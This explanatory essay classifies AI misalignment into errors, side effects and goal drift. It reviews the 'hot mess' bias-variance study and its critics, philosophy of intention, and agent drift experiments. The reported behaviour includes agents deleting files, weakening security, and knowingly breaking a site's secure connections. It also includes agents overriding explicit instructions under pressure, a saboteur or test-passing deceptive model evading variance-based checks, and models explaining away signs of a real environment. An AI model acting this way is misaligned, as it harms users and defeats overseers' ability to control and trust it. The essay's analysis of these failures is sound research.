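A pattern in an agent's errors might still reveal something about its goals. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep erring in the same direction, while a merely unreliable one should err in all directions. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) built on this idea in a blog post proposing the *hot mess theory*. It holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their actions are harder to explain as the pursuit of one consistent goal. If so, a superintelligent machine might be too disorganised to pursue a wrong goal to the end.

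Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists. Four listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. (One person took two roles, but nobody did both rankings.) Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence.

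The survey covers nearly the same range of systems as the universal misalignment claim, but it measures people's impressions of them. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. The way the lists were made could also have affected the results for institutions. Institutions that are neither clever nor well organised rarely become well known, so the famous ones might show a trade-off between intelligence and coherence that institutions in general do not.

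An agent can become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper on which Sohl-Dickstein is also an author, replaced opinions with measurements of AI systems. They borrowed a standard piece of statistics, the *bias-variance decomposition*. Suppose a system attempts the same task many times, the target is t, the results are x, and their average is m. Then:

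average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the system's average result is from the target. The second is the *variance*, which measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the system makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors average to zero.

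Two courier services, each aiming to arrive at noon, show the difference. A minus sign means that the courier was early.

| | Minutes late on four days | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 101 | about 1% |
| Second service | 11, 11, −9, −9 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 | about 99% |

The two services miss noon by the same amounts, so their total error is the same. Hägele and colleagues associate errors like the first service's with systematic misalignment and errors like the second's with industrial accidents.

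### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the decomposition suited to probabilities, and another version gave similar results.

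The firmest finding is that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, in all the models and tasks compared this way. The same was true for software bugs, where length was measured by the number of actions the model took. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

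Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. But Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, yet their errors were much less consistent.

That comparison does not prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both reason for longer and answer more erratically. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Letting a model reason for longer seems to be different from the model doing so on its own.

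### Larger models and the synthetic optimiser

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and the rise was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence also rose somewhat with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

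Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a more artificial experiment. They tested whether a model learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue an objective reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser that moves downhill in small steps on a four-dimensional function shaped like a stretched bowl. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each next step. Then they let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

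Here, bias measured how far the average end point lay from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the end points scattered. Both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster. Small models strayed from the path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

They take this as a sign that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The bowl experiment only weakly supports that prediction, because every path in the training data led to the right place. The models had little opportunity to learn any other goal, so the experiment cannot show how often models trained on messier data would learn one.

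### The critics and the revisions

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint about the bowl experiment. Its main objection is that a system can be biased because it lacks ability, without being inclined towards a different result. The smallest models ended far from the bottom of the bowl because they were bad at the task, so a fall in bias as models grow may only mean that they are becoming more able.

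The critic also argues that the measure ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong, and the critic sees no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. The measure would also rate a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly "coherent". The critic considers the results on model size mixed at best, noting that error-incoherence fell in larger Gemma 3 models on four of the five groups of questions.

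A co-author replied that the name had caused confusion. The study measured whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts, not how many there are or whether they are consistent within a single attempt. The co-author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

Another author apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, arguing that AI companies are working to reduce total error and the study is about what kind of error will remain. If a powerful model's few failures are mostly variance, any stray goal it pursues should at least differ from one run to the next. A deceptive model that secretly pursues its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That answer holds only if the test catches the model pursuing its goal, since a deceptive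 model that behaves perfectly during testing would show neither bias nor variance.

The revisions mostly made the language more exact. In the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the measure was called "incoherence", and models that reasoned for longer became "more incoherent". The later version calls the measure "error-incoherence" and compares the models' failures rather than the models themselves. Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post to call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent" and to identify the result on long tasks as the most robust. They added a paragraph acknowledging that the method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer, which limits what it can establish about hidden or open-ended goals. But the abstract still predicts that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which goes well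 beyond what the experiments show.

### The same numbers from different causes

The first courier service arrives about ten minutes late every day. Its van may be too slow for the hill, its clock may be wrong, or its driver may prefer to stop for coffee. Any of these would produce the same bias, but only the driver's preference is a competing goal. Human slips can be just as regular. In a children's game that Reason describes, the answers to a series of questions are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke". Asked next what the white of an egg is called, the vast majority of people answer "yolk", though they aren't trying to get it wrong.

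Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the difference between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that this second part would come to dominate if the training objective were badly chosen, because a more capable model gets better at pursuing whatever it was trained on. They would expect such a model's errors to become more consistent as its ability grew.

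High variance does not rule out a wrong goal either. If a system should never take some harmful action but takes it in a fraction q of runs, the total squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q. A saboteur that acts in one run in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid being caught, would score 99%. Claude Mythos 5, which took harmful actions in about 45% of replays, would score about 55%, despite its consistent tendency towards finishing the task.

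The score also depends on what the researcher records. A strong chess program may play different moves in every game and still win them all, so a researcher who recorded only its moves would find it inconsistent. Similarly, an AI agent might reach the same unwanted end by a different route each time, and a test that recorded only the routes would make it look inconsistent.

The decomposition is more useful for deciding whether to try again. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces scattered errors, whatever their cause, but not consistent ones. It also helps little when an agent's first attempt has already done something irreversible, such as deleting files.

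The blog post gives a hypothetical example of an incoherent failure, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If the AI's attention wandered, this is an execution error like the bus driver's. If it cares more about poetry than about the reactor, the problem is its goal. An observer couldn't tell which from a single meltdown.

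## Side effects: results nobody was aiming at

A sound plan can go exactly as intended and still do damage. The courier who drove an overloaded van over the wooden bridge delivered the vaccines cold and on time, but destroyed the bridge.

### What an agent intends

Any action has many results besides the ones the agent wants. An *end* is a result the agent ultimately wants, and a *means* is a result the agent brings about because it leads to the end. Every other result is a side effect. The courier's end is to deliver the vaccines, and crossing the river is a means to it. She knows the trip will wear down her tyres, so the wear is a foreseen side effect. If she doesn't know the van is too heavy for the bridge, the bridge's collapse is an unforeseen side effect.

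Foreseen side effects need more explaining, since the agent knew what would happen and went ahead anyway. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), gives the example of a runner who expects a marathon to wear down his sneakers. The runner also intends to reach the track by nine, so he works out how to get there in time. He doesn't work out how to wear down his sneakers, or keep an eye on them during the race to see how the wear is coming along. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, sets out three tests drawn from Bratman's later work. Someone who intends a result normally

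- looks for a way to bring it about,
- rejects options that would prevent it, unless they give up the intention, and
- actually tries to bring it about.

Unlike a saboteur hired by a ferry company to destroy the bridge, the courier isn't looking for ways to break it, would happily use a stronger one, and wouldn't come back to break it if it survived.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned a similar idea into a definition that researchers can test on AI systems by observing their behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but would still light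 the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends the payout but not the loss of the car.

This definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. The law often also counts near-certain side effects as *obliquely* intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) considers a man who plants a bomb on a plane to claim the insurance on it. He does not want the passengers to die, and the bomb may fail to go off. But they will die if it works as he intends, which is enough for oblique intent to murder under Ashton's definition.

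Bratman thinks that what people intend helps to explain and predict their behaviour, while the wider category of what they do *intentionally* helps to determine what they are responsible for. If the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, he wears them down intentionally without intending to.

### Double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that people may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots, one who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and another who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the attack on the military target can be permissible.

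The doctrine of double effect permits an unintended harm only if the good being pursued is important enough to justify it and cannot be achieved without it. A doctor might be justified in giving a dying patient morphine that relieves pain but hastens death, but could not defend treating kidney stones with a lethal dose by calling the death a side effect. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who foresee causing harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it.

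### Merton's five causes

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton lists five reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. He also notes that an unanticipated result need not be bad.

*Ignorance* includes cases where people don't know the relevant facts, where the situation is too complicated for anyone to predict, and where finding out would take more time than people can spare. It belongs with false belief, though the agent, like the courier surprised by the landslide, may have done nothing wrong.

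Merton's second cause, *error*, covers several kinds of failure. People misread the present situation or assume that a method will work because it worked before, and both are false beliefs. They may also choose a good plan and carry it out badly, which is an execution error. Merton also includes people who refuse to look at part of a problem because of what they wish were true. In that case the false belief may come from a fault in the goal, as with the Claude models that explained away signs of a real internet.

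Merton uses the phrase *imperious immediacy of interest* to mean wanting an immediate result so much that one does not consider what else will follow. Suppose villagers who need firewood cut down the trees that hold up the hillside. If they thought the hill would stand without the trees, they had a false belief. But if they never considered the question because they cared only about being warm that night, they were giving too little weight to their own future safety. A settled habit of doing this amounts to a divergent goal, judged against their long-term interests.

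People may also ignore consequences because their *basic values* require an action whatever its results. In an example Merton takes from Max Weber, Protestant ascetics worked hard and spent little out of duty, which made them rich, and their wealth gradually eroded their asceticism. Someone who acts purely from duty may be doing exactly what they set out to do, but an observer who cares about the consequences would see a divergent goal. The gradual loss of asceticism is drift.

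The last cause is the *self-defeating prediction*, in which a public forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton suggests that socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, which slowed this process. A forecaster who overlooks this effect has a false belief. But if the forecast was meant as a warning, its failure may be what the forecaster wanted.

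Merton's causes therefore fall under false belief, execution error, drift and divergent goals. None falls under side effects, because the term "side effect" doesn't name a cause.

### How an omitted concern is driven to an extreme

Foresight would not always prevent side effects. If an agent's objective leaves something out, the agent has a reason to sacrifice it for anything the objective includes, even when the agent can see exactly what will be lost.

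Suppose a shop assistant has ten hours to divide between stocking shelves and cleaning. Both have diminishing returns. The first hour of stocking is worth £20 to the owner, the second £18, and so on down to £2 for the tenth. The first five hours of cleaning are worth £30, £20, £10, £5 and £2. But the owner measures only the stocking, and the assistant cares only about that measurement.

| Hours stocking | Hours cleaning | Value of stocking (counted) | Value of cleaning (not counted) | Total value |
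|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | £80 | £67 | £147 |
| 7 | 3 | £98 | £60 | £158 |
| 8 | 2 | £104 | £50 | £154 |
| 9 | 1 | £108 | £30 | £138 |
| 10 | 0 | £110 | £0 | £110 |

An assistant who starts with five hours of each first makes the owner better off by moving time from cleaning to stocking. The best division is seven and three. But the counted value is still rising at that point, so the assistant keeps going and ends up giving away an hour of cleaning worth £30 for an hour of stocking worth £2. The assistant has nothing against clean floors, and the measure of the shelves is perfectly accurate. (Measures that track their target imperfectly cause a separate problem.)

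Even a small weight on cleaning would make a large difference. If the owner counted cleaning at a tenth of its real value, the first hour of cleaning would count for £3, which is more than the tenth hour of stocking. The assistant would then spend one hour cleaning, which would raise the total from £110 to £138.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot is given an objective that counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them. The robot increases this objective as much as it can.

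If the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, so the world would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a world with some attributes at their minimum is not necessarily terrible. Their stronger theorem needs two further conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each additional unit of an attribute matters less or takes more resources. The second is that some uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the human's welfare down to any level, however low, whichever attributes the human chose to count.

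The condition about minimums matters because welfare can fall without limit only if the uncounted attributes can become far worse than absent. Nobody can clean for less than zero hours, so the shop assistant can cost the owner at most £48 compared with the best division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14, so the loss is limited to about 6.

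The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimising and that nobody changes its objective. Many systems do stop, or have their objectives changed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising one. A shop assistant who stops when the shelves look full has time left for the floor. However, Heylighen thinks that any simple measure of value inevitably leaves out countless constraints. If so, every explicit objective is incomplete, but a system with such an objective need not drive the omitted concerns to an extreme.

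### Remedies since 2016

In AI research, the phrase "negative side effects" became common after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper's examples include a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box, because its objective doesn't account for vases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise the problem as designers leaving out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter.

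One remedy in their model is for the robot to leave every uncounted attribute as it found it. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain for the human. But the list of things to leave alone is long and largely unknown, so researchers have looked for ways to penalise disruption in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that make desirable states harder for the agent to reach. A robot that smashes a vase can never get back to a room with an intact vase, so it is penalised even though nobody listed vases as something to protect. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes such measures as applicable only to fairly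 simple settings, such as grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a small board.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a lot of something its objective leaves out for a tiny gain, because the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, the human can tell it to pursue whatever matters most at the moment and change the instruction before it goes too far. The shop owner could make stocking shelves the only objective until the assistant was spending seven hours on it. An eighth hour would add £6 of stocking but lose £10 of cleaning, so the owner would stop there.

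Recent work has focused on measuring side effects in AI agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 ordinary tasks and counts as "collateral damage" any change the user did not authorise, such as a message the agent sends without knowing which email the user meant. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that finish a harmless task but also delete unrelated files or weaken security settings. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may miss the damage because the finished task reassures them.

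### Foreseen but given no weight

Suppose the courier knows the bridge will probably collapse and drives across anyway, because she doesn't care about bridges. It is not obvious whether the collapse would be just a side effect or the result of a fault in her goals.

From the courier's side, the collapse looks like a side effect, since she fails all of Bratman's tests for intending it. She won't look for other bridges to break, and she would accept a pound to take an equally quick route. A saboteur would refuse the pound and look for a way around any protection the village put up, so anyone trying to prevent the damage would much rather deal with the indifferent courier.

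The villagers have reason to see it differently. They lose the bridge either way, and they lose it because the courier gave no weight to keeping it. She would also blow it up if that saved her a minute, and the collapse would then be a means. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, makes a related point about Bratman's example of a pilot who bombs a munitions plant knowing that the children in a school next door will die. Bratman allows that the same pilot might have bombed the school deliberately if that had been the only option. So even when we know that a harm was a side effect, we don't know what the agent would do if the harm were useful.

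In Peet's main example, a billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and wishes they weren't there, but keeps pumping. He isn't trying to kill them, which suggests he doesn't intend their deaths, but a clear-headed person in his position is choosing between whole outcomes, and the one he chooses includes their deaths. Peet argues that Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*, because he would spare them if he could still fill the house.

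Both labels can apply to the courier's case. "Side effect" describes how the collapse relates to her plan, and "goal misalignment" describes how much the bridge matters to her. The health office wanted no needless damage, so a courier who doesn't care about the bridge gives too little weight to part of what the office wanted. If the office didn't care about bridges either, she would be aligned with the office and misaligned only with the villagers.

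Foreseeing a harm doesn't prove that someone was indifferent to it. Bratman's pilot worried a great deal about the children and concluded that destroying the plant mattered more. He may have been wrong, but he did not ignore them. Failing to foresee a harm doesn't always rule out indifference either, because people who don't care about a risk seldom check for it. If the courier doesn't bother to read the weight limit posted at the bridge, her ignorance comes partly from her indifference.

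The weight the agent gives to the harm matters most, and the best evidence of that weight is how much the agent would give up to avoid the harm. As before, let p be the probability the agent assigns to the harm and H the harm's size by the reference aim. Let c be what the agent must give up to avoid the harm, and w the agent's weight on the harm as a fraction of the correct weight, so that 1 is correct and 0 is no weight. The agent will avoid the harm if w × p × H is greater than c.

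If the bridge is worth £50,000 and the courier thinks it has a 20% chance of collapsing, the expected damage is £10,000. A courier who refuses a £20 detour is giving the bridge less than 1/500 of the right weight, while one who refuses a £9,000 alternative might be giving it nearly the right weight. Refusing to pay a small cost is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than refusing to pay a large one. Refusing the small cost is also roughly what lawyers mean by recklessness, which is running a known and serious risk without good reason. A reckless agent sees the danger correctly but gives it little or no weight.

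AI researchers have built a similar allowance into some designs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a design by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent puts its assigned task first but may give up a set amount of task performance, called "slack", to reduce side effects. With no slack, such an agent would spare the vase only if doing so did not reduce its task performance.

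An agent might refuse an alternative that requires little sacrifice because it doesn't know about it, can't carry it out, or thinks its instructions forbid it, so the experimenter should rule these out first. Behaviour is still a better guide than an observer's sense of whether the agent "meant" the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. An observer's disapproval can therefore influence the judgment of intent that is supposed to justify that disapproval.

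*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a case that needs this sort of test. It finds that when a user wrongly accuses AI agents of a mistake, they damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. In one run, an agent recognised that deleting a setting would disable a website's secure connections, found no replacement certificate, and deleted the setting anyway. The agent foresaw the harm and could easily have reported the problem to the user, which suggests that it gave the outage too little weight. But it might also have believed that the user wanted the setting gone regardless of the consequences. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that the user would welcome a warning, and seeing whether it still deleted the setting.

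## Drift: goals that change over time

Drift is a change in the goal itself, as when a courier comes to care only about speed, perhaps after six months of bonuses for early arrival. A courier who takes a wrong turn or wrecks a bridge can still want the same things at the end of the job as at the start.

### Measuring a change of goal

A claim that her goal has drifted needs a starting point, a period and a measure of how far the goal has moved. One measure would be the longest delay she would accept to keep the load cold. If that was an hour on her first day but only five minutes six months later, her goal has drifted a long way. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems. Testers would repeat the same tests at intervals and compare the results with a dated profile, which would also have an expiry date.

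The amount of drift a study finds can depend heavily on the starting point it uses. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three language models play about 1,200 characters, each with values based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey. The characters held repeated conversations about topics such as water limits for farmers. Relative to their first two conversations, only 1.9% to 6.4% of the characters drifted, depending on the model. But 55% to 68% had failed to express their assigned values in those first conversations.

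The change looks much larger when measured from the assigned values instead. With one model, the share of characters classed as both traditional and concerned with survival rose from 10% in the assigned profiles to 39% by the end. Another AI model classified the characters, so Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate. Even so, a system can miss the reference aim badly while hardly drifting.

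Some definitions of drift suggest that the change is bad. In *Value Drift*, Dakara writes that values often change "in ways that weren't originally intended", and *Measuring What Persists* (2026) holds that an AI agent drifts "when it stops being itself". A definition is more useful if it covers both good and bad changes. A courier who has been selling the vaccines may get to know some of the patients and slowly come to care whether they get their doses. Her goal has also drifted, but towards the office's aim.

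Drift is one way to acquire a goal, and the new goal may be better or worse than the original. If the other courier settles into caring only about speed, she then has a divergent goal. Her current deliveries alone would not distinguish her from a courier who had cared only about speed since she applied.

### Changes that resemble drift

Writers on AI use "drift" for several other things. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes drift in an agent's stored knowledge, in its skills and in its goals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies "goal drift" to agents that stray from a long task through a series of plausible steps, which could happen without any change in their goals.

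Forgetting is easy to confuse with a change of goal. A courier who has forgotten the instruction to keep a load cold may behave just like one who no longer cares about following it, but a reminder would help only the first. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that AI agents never broke a workplace rule when they had the full conversation, but broke it 38% of the time when an automatic summary had left it out. When Chen restored the rule to one model's summary, the violations stopped.

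A gap can also open because the world changes while the goal stays the same, as happens to animals whose inherited habits no longer suit their surroundings. Suppose six blocks of ice have always been enough for the courier's deliveries. In a hotter summer, the six blocks melt by eleven and the load spoils, although she cares about the load as much as ever.

Sometimes the reference aim changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned programming, maths and other tasks into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. They tested eight models on these conversations and on the same final tasks stated all at once. In the hardest version of the conversations, the share of fully correct answers was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when the task was stated at once.

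Conversation length explains little of this. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 when the user stated the task in a single message, 0.73 in a long conversation where the user never changed their mind, and 0.47 in an equally long one where they did. Zhang and colleagues call the failure "intent drift", but the user's aim changed and the models didn't adjust enough.

### Who may call it drift?

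People also change their goals on purpose. Suppose the courier decides, after a year of talking to nurses, that reaching remote patients matters more to her than punctuality. Another courier comes to the same view because a manipulative boss has kept her frightened and short of sleep for months. The two end up with the same goal, but most people would object only to the second change.

The difference seems to lie in the process. The first courier could see what was happening and could have stopped or turned back. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* starts from *value malleability*, the idea that values can change, and argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should therefore avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

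Being able to turn back can't be the whole test, though. A gambler who books a month in a locked clinic gives up the option of leaving, but the change may still be entirely the gambler's own. A good process also doesn't guarantee a good result, since people can reason carefully and freely towards a terrible goal.

It is also unclear whose values should decide. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises the problem for people thinking about having a child, who may expect parenthood to change what they value. They could consult their present values or their later ones. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring like his friends. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy about it. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he chose right: "Who is asking? Who is answering,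 and on whose behalf?"

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who tries to guard against a change in his own values. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks, because he would then be only a "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. Parfit thinks she is right to regard herself as bound to the young man, who no longer exists and so cannot release her from the promise.

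Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit's position is inconsistent. On Parfit's view, nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised.

Beck's objection suggests that an earlier self has no automatic authority over a later one. If the reference aim is a person's own, we can use the starting point to measure how far the person has moved, but not to judge whether the move was a mistake. Delegated work is simpler. The courier may revise her own values but not the office's instructions, and if she can no longer accept them, she can say so or resign. If she quietly starts doing a different job, the office can fairly call it drift, however carefully she thought about it.

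### Pressure and habit

The experiments on AI agents mostly concern delegated goals of this kind. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told them to switch.

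The drift score measures how much less of the available money an agent put into stocks suited to its goal when it was under this pressure. An agent that put in 80% without the pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. The baseline is a separate run, not an earlier point in the same one. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs and counted any rise as zero, so chance alone could produce a small positive average, but not the large ones they found. Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37.

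Drift fell sharply when the instructions described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one. This suggests some of the original drift came from the agent's uncertainty about what the fund wanted. A human manager who kept getting emails from the fund's investors might also wonder whether the first instruction still stood, without necessarily having adopted a new goal.

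In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they tended to keep pursuing profits afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, although in the most difficult conditions it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held.

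When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that the agents had not simply lost track of the instruction. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. The agents were apparently copying what they seemed to have done before, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

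Copying an old routine resembles the strong habit intrusions behind many human slips, so some of this drift may be execution error. The evidence for a changed goal is stronger for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers combined the temporary profit phase with pressure and asked the models at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini named something close to the competing goal in a large majority of runs. Even that change may have been shallow. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that such drift happens without retraining, so a fresh conversation with no saved memory should undo it.

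### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models do much better on the same test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave eight models the profit goal and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure except in GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

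The two agents together drifted, since the fund first sought profit and later sought something else. The second agent contributed by treating the first one's conduct as a guide to its own. It is odd to say that the second agent's own goals changed, because it had not been pursuing any in that run before it took over.

Several models that took over in the version with a temporary goal knew what they were supposed to do and put new money into the right stocks, but they kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it looks more like a failure to carry out the goal. In the pressure version, GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly stated that the budget included existing holdings, so it had probably misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers changed the official goal halfway through another test, Qwen3-235B and the standard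 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one, much like the models that ignored a user's change of mind.

A drift score doesn't measure whether a change is for the worse. In a hospital version, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round. An agent earned a perfect score by putting insured patients first throughout, so one that switched to treating the sickest first would have counted as drifting, even though most people would consider its new goal better.

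### Older preferences coming out

An agent may have preferences from its training before anyone gives it a goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by reversing the instructions. The researchers gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One version told the agent to leave users' records identifiable to make the data more useful, and the opposite version told it to anonymise them. Other pairs set convenience or speed against security. The researchers ran each version ten times with code comments arguing against the instruction and ten times without.

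GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to leave records identifiable when there were no such comments, but nearly always broke it when there were. When its instructions put speed ahead of security, comments favouring security raised its violation rate to 100% by the ninth task. It rarely broke the instructions that favoured privacy or security. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on two of the three pairs. Grok Code Fast 1 instead stopped anonymising records when the comments stressed how useful the data was.

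Opposite instructions failed at different rates, which suggests that GPT-5 mini and Haiku already favored privacy and security, and that the comments gave them a reason to act on that preference. If long tasks weakened any goal equally, the rates should have been about the same. The models' values may not have changed at all during the run.

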